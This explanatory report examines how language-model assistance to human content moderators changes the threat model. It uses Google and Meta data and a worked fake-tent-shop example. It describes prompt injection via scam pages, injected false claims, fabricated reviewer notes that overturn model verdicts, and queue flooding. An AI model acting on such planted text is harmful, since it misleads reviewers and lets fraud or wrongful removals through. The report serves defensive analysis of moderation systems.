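# AI Assistance for Human Content Moderators and How It Changes the Threat Model

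## How human review of online content works and what AI assistance adds

Content moderation means enforcing an online platform's rules about what people may post. Platforms divide the work between software, which can scan everything, and human reviewers, who decide whether a particular item breaks a rule. In recent years, some platforms have also used large language models, AI systems that read and write text, to help reviewers. When a reviewer opens an item, the model's output appears next to it, such as a suggested verdict or a highlighted phrase. Here, AI assistance means anything an AI system adds to what the reviewer sees.

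AI assistance can make reviewers more accurate. It also gives anyone who can influence the model a way to influence reviewers, and it can expose thousands of them to the same source of error. How serious these problems are depends a good deal on how human review works.

### The review queue

An item usually reaches a reviewer because a classifier (software that scores content for likely violations) flags it, a user reports it, or the person who posted it appeals its removal. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024) point out in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, a study from Google, that reviewers also label the examples used to train classifiers. A reviewer's mistake may therefore end up in the training data for the next version of the classifier.

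The reviewer sees the item, the rule in question and usually some context, such as the page where a comment appeared and the other comments in the conversation. The reviewer then decides whether the item violates the rule. A large platform may collect decisions from several reviewers and reconcile them. Choosing what to do about a violation, such as removing the item, is a separate step.

Reviewers may need the context around a comment to judge whether it breaks a rule. Thomas and colleagues had researchers recheck 500 comments without that context. Of the 100 comments that trained reviewers had allowed, the researchers could not decide about 15 and thought another 8 broke a rule. A comment urging someone to shoot a horse could be a threat or a reference to a video game.

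Reviewers' time is scarce mainly because of volume. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), people produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and a human takes seconds to minutes to judge one. Human review is also expensive. Thomas and colleagues estimated that a human label cost on the order of a hundred times as much as a language model's. Expertise is even harder to get, because rules change, sometimes quickly, and many decisions require knowledge of a region's language, politics and humor. The work also wears people down, since much of it involves prolonged exposure to disturbing content.

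Reviewers spend a lot of their scarce attention on harmless material. The Google queue that Thomas and colleagues studied handled user reports under more than 20 policies, and reviewers found that roughly 90% of those reports were wrong.

### Counting mistakes

For example, a queue might hold 1,000 reported comments, of which 100 break the rules. A reviewer marks 120 comments as violating, 90 of them correctly. The 10 violating comments the reviewer missed are false negatives. The 30 permitted comments the reviewer marked are false positives.

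Recall is the share of all violating content that the reviewer caught, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of the reviewer's "violating" verdicts that were right, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is much less informative in a queue like this one, because someone who passed all 1,000 comments without reading them would be 90% accurate and catch no violations.

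Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted in the third quarter of 2025. For the same quarter, according to Global Dating Insights, it put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. The figures are compatible, since about one in eight Instagram removals was a mistake but those mistakes were a tiny fraction of all posts.

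None of these ratios accounts for people trying to cause the errors. That requires a threat model, which is a description of what needs protecting, from whom, what those people can do, and where they can reach the system. In the example, suppose a fraud ring wrote some of the 100 violating comments. The platform needs to protect its ability to catch them. The ring can choose the wording of its comments and open new accounts, and it reaches the system through its posts. A recall of 90% is then less reassuring, because all 10 missed comments may be the ring's.

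### Five ways to combine a model with reviewers

Thomas and colleagues describe five design patterns. In each, a language model takes the item and the policy text as input and classifies whether the item violates the policy.

| Pattern | What the model does | What reviewers still do |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Takes clearly harmless items out of the queue | Judge everything that remains |
| Fast escalation | Sends clearly violating items straight to enforcement, or to the head of the queue | Judge the rest, and the items at the head of the queue |
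| Autonomous rating | Gives the verdict on every item | Nothing, unless someone appeals |
| Checking human verdicts | Rates the same items as the reviewer and triggers another look where the verdicts differ | Give the first verdict and settle the differences by majority vote |
| Assisting the reviewer | Adds highlights or explanations to the item | Judge the item with these in view |

One model can serve all five. It gives a probability that the answer is yes, as well as a yes or no, and the operator chooses how high that probability must be for an item to count as violating. A low cut-off misses few violations but flags a lot of harmless material. Raising it makes the flags more reliable but misses more violations. Filtering needs a low cut-off, while fast escalation needs a high one.

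The team tested the patterns on 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged, using PaLM 2, a Google model since replaced by later ones. They assumed that half the items in each queue were violating. Filtering could discard 54.5% to 98.2% of the harmless comments, depending on the policy, while still passing 99% of the violating ones to a person. Fast escalation at 95% precision caught 99.7% of election misinformation but only 48.8% of harassment. On its own, the model matched the reviewers' verdicts 90.1% to 98.2% of the time.

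In the checking pattern, the model and reviewers differed on 5,896 of 80,000 verdicts, and the researchers examined 400 of these by hand. They sided with the model slightly more often on hate speech (49% to 43%) and with the reviewer more often on violent extremism (50% to 34%). The researchers were not trained reviewers, so the exact percentages may not be reliable, but the results give little support to a rule of always deferring to the model or the reviewer.

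The gains from filtering were smaller on a live queue. Thomas and colleagues ran the model silently alongside normal review for 30 days, on 2,700 items, and estimated that it could have removed 41.5% of the volume at a recall of 95.1%. If nine reports in ten were harmless there too, the model would have removed a little under half of the harmless items. It would also have kept about one violating item in twenty from reaching a person.

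The model's influence depends on where a human decision remains and what the reviewer knows when making it. Autonomous rating leaves no human decision until somebody appeals, and Thomas and colleagues advise against sending the appeal back to the same model. Filtering leaves many decisions to reviewers and gives them no information about any one item, though what the model withholds can still mislead them. Fast escalation moves an item to the head of the queue, where its position gives the reviewer a hint of how the model rated it. With checking, much depends on whether the people who settle a disagreement know that there was one, and how the model rated the item.

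Assistance is the pattern in which the model's output bears directly on a person's judgment. It comes in several forms:

- a verdict, or a score for how likely a violation is
- a highlight on the words that seem to matter
- an explanation of why the item does or does not break the rule
- a summary of long material
- a background note on the author, the claim or the event

An AI verdict or score recommends a decision. Background notes and summaries add context about the content, its author or its claims, and leave the decision open, at least formally. Highlights and explanations fall somewhere in between, because a reviewer can usually guess the AI's verdict from them.

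*Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by another Google team, covers language models at four stages of a platform's work: labeling training data, detecting abuse, review and appeals, and auditing. For the review stage, it describes models that summarize video transcripts and long comment threads for the reviewer and draft explanations that refer to the policy. The team expects this to make enforcement more consistent and give affected users clearer reasons.

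These forms differ in how easily a reviewer can check them. A highlight leaves the whole text in view, so a reviewer who doubts it can read the surrounding sentences. A summary of a two-hour transcript replaces the transcript, and checking it properly means going through the transcript anyway. According to Help Net Security's *Google study finds LLMs are embedded at every stage of abuse detection*, the survey also covers research in which fluent writing made reviewers more willing to accept wrong explanations.

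### The Google pilot

Thomas and colleagues also tested assistance on real work, in an early pilot with reviewers at a large platform. They had the model output the keywords behind its verdict and highlighted those words in the text under review. Reviewers who had opted in judged somewhat over 500 items this way over two weeks. They compared these verdicts with the same reviewers' verdicts on a similar number of items in the previous two weeks, without the highlights.

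Recall rose by 9 percentage points and precision by 11, as judged by Google's existing quality controls, with no statistically significant change in review time. It is not certain that the highlights caused these gains.

The rise in precision is the more surprising of the two results. The team had simplified the policies in the model's instructions so that it would miss as little as possible. For example, a rule against dehumanising people because of their race might become a rule against mentioning anyone's race. Such instructions make the model flag a lot of permitted content, which the team counted on reviewers to reject. Reviewers' precision rose on average, which is decent evidence that they were still reading the content, because simply following the highlights should have made them less precise.

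But the design leaves other explanations open. The volunteers may have been more inclined than other reviewers to use a new tool well. The two periods contained different items, and any other change between them, such as in the mix of reports or the reviewers' experience, could be mistaken for an effect of the highlights. The pilot also covered only English content and did not test what would happen if someone tried to exploit the highlights.

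Thomas and colleagues give no separate result for items on which the highlights were wrong, which is the most important gap for this subject. An average gain can hide a large loss on those items. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers catch 80% of violating content unaided. With assistance, they catch 95% of the nine in ten violating items where the highlight points to the right words, but only 35% of the rest, where it points to the wrong words or to nothing. Overall recall rises by 9 points to 89%, the same gain as in the pilot, but recall on the items the model gets wrong falls by more than half. An adversary would want to post those items.

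There is no evidence that this happened at Google, but the published figures cannot rule it out. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged the "risk of biasing human raters to agree with the LLM rater", a form of automation bias. They also listed prompt injection, in which text inside a post acts as an instruction, among the risks to the model.

### Review at Meta in 2025 and 2026

In the largest publicly visible change since that pilot, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has been moving review itself to language models, beyond using them to assist reviewers. It began with filtering. In a 2025 statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, the company wrote that it was using language models to remove items from review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule.

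In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Staff at vendors such as Accenture have long reviewed posts by hand (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a system takes over only after it has consistently outperformed the existing methods in all of the company's tests, which include a comparison with its most experienced reviewers.

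By June, language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, and the company planned to raise the share to 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the same report, adds that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions.

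Meta defends the change on grounds of accuracy. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) quotes the company's November 2026 statement to the Guardian, which said that its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more actual violations. If "mistakes" means false positives, the model would wrongly flag 26 comments instead of 30 in the queue of 1,000 above, and catch 99 violating comments instead of 90. Both are real improvements, and there is no particular reason to doubt that a current model can achieve them.

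But the figure is an average. In March Meta had reported a fall in mistakes of more than 60% for one category, adult sexual solicitation. If the tests are comparable, the gains elsewhere must have been much smaller, and in some categories or languages there may have been none. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the accounts it consulted do not explain what counted as an error or which languages the tests covered. Meta also did not say in its statement whether the humans in the comparison had AI assistance, so the result does not show whether a model alone does better than a reviewer with a model's help.

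Several of Meta's own employees are less satisfied. They told the Guardian anonymously that "skeleton teams" now do the work, some at half their former size, and that the systems misread context, especially outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up. One of the Financial Times's sources made a similar complaint and thought the rollout was too fast for so little oversight. These are only a few people, and those whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reasons to object. But their complaint and Meta's figures can both be true, since a system may make fewer mistakes overall and still repeatedly get the same kind of post wrong. Employees also said, according to Infobae, that a fault in a fast automated system reaches more users than one person's mistake would. In its report for the last quarter of 2025, Meta disclosed a small example of this, a bug that had very briefly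 more than doubled the number of false positives.

Meta says it will leave people the most complex decisions, reports to law enforcement, and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Outsiders can't easily tell how much human attention an appeal gets in practice. The Next Web (2026) describes a business owner whose appeal Meta refused after a week, telling him or her that no further review was possible. It also reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for humans to review appeals. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, collected 296 cases from the first half of 2026 in which the user had appealed. Infobae reports that the group could document a reply in only 98 of them, and could not tell whether a person had written it. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, recommended human review for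 the hard cases.

Fewer people are therefore deciding a harder mix of cases. These cases also have the longest threads to read and the most policy to apply, and Kath and colleagues recommend summaries and drafted explanations for them. Neither of Meta's March announcements describes what its remaining reviewers see on screen beside the item.

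## What the threat model looks like with and without assistance

Suppose a fraudster builds a fake online shop that takes card payments for tents and never ships them, then buys an ad that links to it. The ad and the page both break the platform's rules. Following them through review, first without AI assistance and then with it, helps show where assistance gives outsiders a new way to influence the decision.

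### The advertisement in unaided review

Even unaided review involves some AI, because software determines what reaches a reviewer. At Meta, automated tools check each ad before it runs, usually within 24 hours. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, this check may cover the ad's images, video, text, targeting information and linked page, and Meta also reviews the advertiser's account. Nearly all of this material comes from the advertiser. A person may look at the ad if the automated result is unclear, or if a cheated customer reports it later.

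The ad then waits in a queue. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes one scheduling method that ranks items by how many people will probably see them, how severe the violation is likely to be, and how long the review will take. The next available reviewer with the right skills, such as knowing the language, gets the top item. The reviewer can keep it, remove it, transfer it to another queue or put it back. If the tent shop looks only mildly suspicious, its ad may wait a long time behind more alarming items.

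Once the reviewer opens the ad, the fraudster has to deceive a person, usually with a copied logo, invented customer reviews and a plausible address. The fraudster may also show the reviewer a different page from the one customers get, though Meta prohibits ads that disguise their destination page. The reviewer may be tired or may not know what a good tent costs. If the reviewer approves the ad, it runs, and the approval may become a training example for the next classifier.

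Unaided review can fail at every step, but the reviewer sees each piece of information at its source. They read the shop's claims on the shop's own page, and they read the complaints directly.

### Where assistance adds trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where material controlled by an outsider enters a part of the system that others rely on. Suppose a language model prepares a note for the reviewer from the ad, the page, the account's record, user reports and a web search. The note says the ad is probably permitted, the shop is an established family retailer, and the complaints are mostly about slow delivery.

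| Boundary | Who can influence what crosses it | Unaided review | Assisted review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad and page to model | The advertiser | The reviewer reads both directly | The note may repeat the shop's claims, or reflect instructions planted in the page |
| Outside sources to model | Anyone who can publish or edit them | The reviewer looks up a few, if there is time | The note condenses sources that the reviewer may never open |
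| Account data and reporters' notes to model | The account holder, customers, rivals | The reviewer sees a record and separate complaints | The note merges them into one description |
| Model to reviewer | All of these people, through the model | Absent | The reviewer may accept a wrong verdict or a misleading note |
| Reviewer's decision to training data | All of these people, through the reviewer | Reviewers' own mistakes enter the data | The model's mistakes can enter the data as human decisions |

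Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives the platform's instructions and the advertiser's words as a single run of text. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (2026) reports a scam page with text aimed at an AI ad checker, though the team knew of no confirmed case of such text fooling a deployed checker.

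The fraudster may not need an instruction, since a false claim will do if the model passes it on. Injected context means instructions or false claims that an outsider gets into the AI's input and that then shape what the reviewer sees. Most reviewers would discount "family business since 2009" on the shop's own page as an advertiser's boast. When a note from the platform says "established family retailer", the same claim looks like something the platform has checked.

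David C passes on a useful rule that when a model able to take actions processes a party's material, its privileges should drop to that party's level. By the same reasoning, a statement drawn from the advertiser's page deserves about as much trust as the advertiser, wherever it appears on the screen.

Outside sources raise a similar problem. A web search may find praise written by the fraudster or criticism written by a competitor. A reviewer who opens a site can at least see its name and what else it publishes, but a model that summarizes five sites in one sentence tends to leave those clues out.

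Account data can also mislead a model, even though the platform records much of it. A stolen account comes with its owner's clean history, so a model that summarizes the history will describe the owner. Attackers can also exploit notes attached to the case, whether these come from people who reported the ad or from an earlier reviewer. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that false notes in the style of a reviewer could overturn models' correct verdicts in both directions, so that hateful posts passed and harmless ones counted as hateful.

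Assistance adds a boundary between the model and the reviewer that doesn't exist in unaided review. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, describe assisted decisions as a chain in which a model takes an input and returns a prediction and an explanation, and a person considers both and decides. They argue that security analysis has to cover the whole chain, because an attacker can leave a wrong prediction unchanged and alter only how the explanation presents it. In the tent case, a careful reviewer might open the page after seeing only "probably permitted", but might not if the same verdict came with a tidy account of the shop's history.

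Meta trains its models on reviewers' past decisions, and platforms can also include such decisions in a model's instructions as worked examples. When Thomas and colleagues deliberately reversed the verdict on one such example, accuracy on election misinformation fell by 4.6 percentage points for the larger of their two models and 7.2 for the smaller. If the reviewer approves the tent ad because of the note, the model may later receive its own mistake labeled as human judgment.

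### Adversaries and their aims

The fraudster wants a platform to approve violating content. They control the ad, the page and the account, can publish material elsewhere, and need only some of their attempts to succeed. Meta lets an advertiser edit a rejected ad and submit it again as a new one, so a rejection need not be much of a setback. Meta removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone had reported them. The other 8%, nearly 13 million ads, stayed up long enough for someone to report them.

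A different adversary wants the platform to remove someone else's permitted content. A competitor of an honest tent shop can't edit the shop's ad or page, but it can file reports and post complaints elsewhere, so it depends on the boundaries that carry reports and outside sources. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) calls this weaponized reporting, and its most extreme example is a false emergency call that sends armed police to someone's home. Without assistance, a reviewer sees ten false reports as ten complaints from strangers and may notice that they all sound alike. An AI summary could hide that similarity by reducing them to "multiple customers report non-delivery".

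Other adversaries may want to exhaust the platform's capacity to review anything. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) describes an adversary who tries to overwhelm reviewers by sending large amounts of material that a detector will flag, and points out that any system with human reviewers has this weakness. False reports can do similar damage. *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* uses the term "poison reports" for those meant to harm the platform itself by making true reports harder to recognize.

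Assistance can work for or against this third kind of adversary. A model can sort through a flood far more cheaply than people can, but the adversary can also try to overload the model. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, keeps a list of threats to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The list includes attacks on an AI system's computing capacity and attacks that exploit the cognitive limits of the people overseeing it. A fraudster might also flood a review queue because hurried reviewers have less time to open the page and more reason to rely on the note.

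### Failures that need no adversary

Many wrong approvals involve no attack on the AI, and some come from a threshold that the platform chose. *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports, based on internal documents, that Meta's systems blocked ads only at 95% certainty of fraud. An ad that scored 90% could have kept running however clumsy it was. The entry also reports that such ads brought in up to 10% of Meta's annual revenue, which makes the threshold harder to treat as a purely technical choice.

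Some errors come from the way a platform sets up the model. Thomas and colleagues compared a single set of instructions containing 40 policy clauses with a separate set for each policy. With the single set, the larger model's accuracy on election misinformation was 13.7 points lower, probably because that policy came last. Models can also lack knowledge of recent events, including new kinds of scam.

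Summaries and explanations can omit the words that make a post harmful. Research covered in Kath and colleagues' survey found that language models frequently censor toxic expressions when they explain a post. A reviewer who relied on such an explanation could miss a violation that was plain in the original. The survey also covers work in which some models consistently flagged too little abuse and others too much, depending on how their developers had trained them.

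A platform can estimate how common these accidental failures are by checking a random sample, and the estimate will hold reasonably well until the content or the model changes. The estimate doesn't apply to attacks, because an adversary chooses which items to send and can target an accidental weakness after noticing it. For example, a model that is unreliable on 3% of ordinary ads may be unreliable on nearly all of a fraudster's ads.

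### When the average improves and the attacker does too

The effect of assistance on violating content comes down to four numbers. In unaided review, reviewers miss a share m_0 of violating items. With assistance, they miss a share m_r of the items on which the AI is right and m_w of those on which it is wrong. The AI is wrong on a share e of all violating items. The miss rate with assistance is then

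M = (1 − e) · m_r + e · m_w

This is a weighted average. It starts at m_r, when the AI is never wrong, and rises in a straight line to m_w, when the AI is always wrong. If right advice helps reviewers and wrong advice hurts them, assistance beats unaided review only while

e < (m_0 − m_r) / (m_w − m_r)

In an example with invented numbers, unaided reviewers miss 20% of violating items, while assisted reviewers miss 8% when the AI is right and 50% when it is wrong. Assistance then reduces misses as long as the AI is wrong on fewer than about 29% of violating items (0.12 / 0.42).

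On ordinary items, the AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers miss about 10%, half as many as before. But one adversary has found a way to make the AI wrong on 60% of the adversary's items, and reviewers miss 33% of that adversary's items. If 2% of violating items come from this adversary, 10,000 violating items divide up as follows.

| Invented example | Items | Missed in unaided review | Missed with assistance |
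|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,800 | 1,960 | 990 |
| Attacked | 200 | 40 | 66 |
| All | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,056 |

With assistance, the overall miss rate drops by almost half, from 20% to about 10.6%, but the adversary gets two-thirds more items through.

The platform would struggle to notice the attack in its overall miss rate, which rises by only half a percentage point from 10.1%. An audit of 1,000 violating items could easily be off by a full point through chance alone. With these numbers, assisted review would do worse overall than unaided review only if the adversary accounted for more than about 43% of all violating items.

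The audit also needs someone to decide which items were violating, and their labeling can change the result. In a recent report, Meta's measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes to review workflows, which affect how reviewers label the samples. If auditors see the same misleading note as the original reviewers, the audit won't count some of the violations those reviewers missed.

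A platform can try to lower e by making the model harder to fool, or lower m_w by making reviewers better at catching the model's mistakes. Lowering m_w can matter just as much. If reviewers in the example missed only 25% of items when the AI was wrong, the break-even point would rise to 71%. The adversary would get 18% of its items through while fooling the AI 60% of the time, slightly less than in unaided review. If m_w were no higher than m_0, assistance would be no worse than unaided review at any error rate. The actual value of m_w depends on how readily reviewers follow wrong advice, which researchers have measured in several settings.

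The same arithmetic applies to permitted content, with wrongful removals in place of misses. Here the rival who files false reports is the one trying to raise e.

The formula simplifies by treating m_w as one number, but a wrong verdict with a convincing explanation may fool more reviewers than one without an explanation. If so, an adversary who can influence the explanation could raise both e and m_w.

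### Unaided reviewers are deceived too

The example also assumed that an unaided reviewer would catch the adversary's items as often as any others. This may overestimate unaided reviewers, because scammers have long experience deceiving people, and some of their tricks work better on people than on models. If the tent shop would get past 40% of unaided reviewers, a miss rate of 33% with assistance would be an improvement, even against an adversary who fools the AI more than half the time.

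Meta's experience lends this objection some support. Meta reports that in early tests, one system found and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details, none of which any existing review team had caught. Another stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A person looking at each change separately would have seen nothing wrong. Meta also says the AI identified a fake sporting goods shop, much like the one in the tent example, from the combination of a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. When Meta tested the system more broadly, views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

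More recently, Meta has trained a language model to find ads that look harmless but are strongly suspected of covertly directing people to illegal content or harmful activity, according to MediaPost's *Meta: We're Using AI To Fight Child Sex Abuse Ads* (2026). An unaided reviewer who judged such an ad by its appearance would probably approve it.

The company picked these examples, and they show what AI systems can detect, not how reviewers use a system's advice. But they are good reason to think that the right note could help a lot. For example, a reviewer could easily miss that an address is one letter away from a known retailer's, but could check it in a few seconds after reading a note about it. This assistance also makes the fraudster's job harder, but only if the reviewer still looks at the page, because the page then has to get past both a person and a model.

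### Why the model and the reviewer are not two independent checks

If an AI and a human reviewer act as two checks, a violation gets through only if both fail. The chance of that is the product of their separate miss rates, but only if they fail independently. In the invented example, an AI that misses 5% of violating items and a reviewer who misses 20% would then both miss only 1%.

That multiplication is valid only if the reviewer is no more likely to miss an item when the AI is wrong about it. Once the reviewer sees the AI's answer, the second factor should be m_w, or 50%. The AI and the reviewer then both miss 2.5% of ordinary violating items. The share of the adversary's items that both miss rises from 12% to 30%.

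Hiding the AI's answer from the moderator removes the most direct way for the AI's mistake to affect the moderator's decision. The two judgments still aren't fully independent, since a good forgery may fool both. The checking pattern has this advantage as long as the people who settle disagreements can't see the AI's answer either.

Adding reviewers doesn't solve the problem if they all see the same note. Suppose three people vote on each item and the majority decides. If each misses 20% of violating items independently, the majority misses about 10%. But if all three see the same wrong note, and it raises each reviewer's chance of missing the violation to 50%, the majority also misses it half the time, which is no better than a single reviewer who saw that note.

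Assistance also makes the platform's measurements of its own model less reliable. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* summarizes scheduling research, some of which assumes that a human reviewer observes an item's true severity. Platforms make a similar assumption when they use reviewers' verdicts to measure a model's accuracy. In the example, the AI is wrong on 120 of the adversary's 200 items. After seeing the AI's verdicts, reviewers correct only 60 of these errors, and the platform records the other 60 as cases where the human and the AI agreed.

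## Why reviewers follow wrong advice

How well assisted review holds up against an attack depends largely on m_w, the share of violations that reviewers miss when the AI is wrong. This share can be high because people often accept automated advice without checking it enough. Psychologists call this automation bias, and studied it in pilots and doctors long before language models existed.

### Errors of commission and omission

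*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition of automation bias, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The definition covers errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it.

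If a note wrongly describes an honest tent shop as a likely fraud and the reviewer takes down its ad, the reviewer has made an error of commission. A rival who files false reports hopes for this error. The fraudster with the fake shop needs an error of omission, which only requires that the note mention nothing suspicious and that the reviewer approve the ad without opening the page.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the early research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They explained both complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and biased decisions in terms of attention, though other researchers had usually treated the two as separate problems. They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A reviewer with a long queue and several policies to remember is in much the same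 position.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes a later systematic review of decision support in medicine, which found that wrong advice led clinicians into errors of commission. The way a system presented its advice and the effort needed to verify it both affected the result. A platform controls how the advice is presented and can influence how much effort it takes to verify.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools. People follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgment is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts the bias. Its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the decision.

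### Why agreeing is easier than checking

Agreeing with the AI usually takes less work than disagreeing. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this extra work in an experiment with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants looked at tables of company emissions and checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from them. In fact the researchers had chosen the figures, and four of the last seven were wrong. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one.

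Those who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra effort therefore made people more likely to accept a figure without lowering their average accuracy. The same shift would do harm on an adversary's items, where the advice is wrong much more often. A review tool that requires a written reason only when the reviewer overrules the AI could easily cause this shift.

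Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first answer one sees, makes checking less effective. A reviewer who has already read "probably permitted" may open the shop's page looking for reasons to agree. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for evidence altogether, perhaps because they have handed responsibility for the decision to the machine.

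AI assistance also directs reviewers' attention. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten mammogram readers judge 60 cases unaided. Six weeks later, the readers judged cases with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious regions. Where the tool had failed to mark a cancer, their median sensitivity (the medical term for recall) fell from 71% to 39%. In the notation used earlier, m_0 was 29% and m_w was 61% on these cases.

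Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these cases only slightly less than they had unaided (0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47), yet their sensitivity fell by 32 points. Some readers presumably looked at the tumor, saw that the tool had not marked it, and decided it was harmless. If reviewers treat highlights the same way, keeping the full text in view won't be enough to stop them from missing violations that the tool fails to highlight.

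A reviewer who wrongly follows the AI can point to its advice, while one who wrongly overrules it has no such excuse. The effect of responsibility is harder to study, but some evidence from aviation suggests that it matters. *Check the box!*, a paper on personnel selection, describes flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias. In another simulation, two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone, which is another reason to doubt that a second reviewer who sees the same note adds much protection.

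The way language models write may also lead reviewers to follow wrong advice. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, argue that confident phrasing, citations and a professional tone lead people to mistake polish for reliability. This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluent language makes automation bias more likely.

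### When deferring is reasonable

Reviewers who follow wrong advice are not always being lazy, because deferring to the AI can be a sensible bet. In the previous section's invented figures, an unaided reviewer misses 20% of violating items and the AI misses 5%. If their errors are independent, then out of 1,000 violating items, there are 190 that only the AI would catch and 40 that only the reviewer would catch. The AI is therefore right in 83% of their disagreements about violating items.

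Now suppose an adversary makes the AI wrong on 60% of the adversary's items, while the reviewer still misses 20%. Out of 1,000 of these items, only the AI would catch 80 and only the reviewer would catch 480. Deferring to the AI would now be a mistake in six out of seven disagreements. But the reviewer sees the same kind of note as before and can't easily tell that the odds have changed.

### Experiments on moderation

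*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help people notice subtle prejudice. In the study, 454 people recruited online acted as reviewers and judged 30 short posts. Ten posts were easy to judge, ten were subtly toxic, and ten looked toxic but were harmless. For each post, participants chose one of four actions, from allowing it to blocking it.

One group saw only the posts, and another also saw who a post targeted. The other two groups saw a full explanation, which for a toxic post gave the target and the implied stereotype. Experts wrote the explanations for one of these groups, and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old, wrote them for the other. Each group's accuracy was as follows.

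| What participants saw | Subtly toxic posts | Harmless posts that looked toxic | Easy posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 44.1% | 56.0% | 85.4% | 61.8% |
| Targeted group only | 45.9% | 57.7% | 81.5% | 61.7% |
| Machine-written explanation | 46.5% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 61.8% |
| Expert-written explanation | 51.3% | 63.7% | 84.4% | 66.5% |

Expert-written explanations raised accuracy on subtly toxic posts by 7.2 percentage points, and machine-written ones raised it by 2.4. But accuracy on harmless posts that looked toxic fell by about 2 points with the machine-written explanations, which left no overall gain. The differences for machine-written explanations are small and may be partly due to chance.

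Two posts show how the same kind of assistance can help or mislead. Among participants who saw only the post, 39.7% flagged one that mocked a transgender person. With a correct machine-written explanation, 60.2% did. Another post joked that people in Alabama marry their relatives, but the model wrongly explained it as a harmless joke about two websites. That explanation lowered the share who flagged the post from 55.4% to 39.8%. Zhang and colleagues picked these posts as illustrations, so effects this large may not be typical.

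The model's explanations were right for only six of the ten subtly toxic posts. GPT-4 was right for eight, and current models would probably do better. This improvement lowers e, the AI's error rate, but doesn't show whether people would catch the remaining errors.

Explanations also slowed participants down, from a median of 10.6 seconds per post to about 15. Even the one- or two-word label naming the targeted group slowed them, so reading time can't be the main reason. Zhang and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign of more careful thought. If they are right, participants sometimes followed wrong explanations even when thinking more carefully.

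In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 experienced professional reviewers at Snapchat judge 2,400 English posts each. For a third of the posts, the reviewers saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the rule that the post supposedly broke. For the rest, they saw tags on the phrases that supposedly broke the rule, such as the target and the dehumanizing comparison. The team took the tags from an existing dataset because the best published model for producing them was not accurate enough.

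The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average decision time. Showing the general rule saved no time, and most reviewers said they looked at it only when in doubt. Neither kind of help significantly changed accuracy, even on posts where the team had planted errors. This is the most encouraging result on professional reviewers, but how much it shows depends heavily on the details of the planted errors.

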